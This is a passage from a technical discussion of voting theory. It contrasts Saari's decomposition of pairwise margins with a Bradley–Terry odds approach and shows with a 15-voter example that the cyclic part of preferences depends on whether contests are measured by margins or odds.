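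But a unanimous electorate of 70 would have a spin of the same size, so a spin too large to be due to chance doesn't show that the electorate has cyclic preferences. "Noise" is also a poor description of something that appears even when all voters agree. Saari's argument about one-place and two-place preferences avoids this problem.

Even then, the size of the cyclic part depends on whether we measure each contest by its margin or its odds. Singh and Davidov suggest extending their method to yes-or-no comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of winning multiply along a ranking. Suppose 15 voters prefer A to B by 10 to 5, B to C by 10 to 5, and A to C by 12 to 3. The odds are 2 to 1, 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Because 2 times 2 is 4, they fit the model exactly and leave no cyclic part. But the margins are 5, 5 and 9, so Saari's decomposition gives a cyclic part of a third of a vote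 in each contest.
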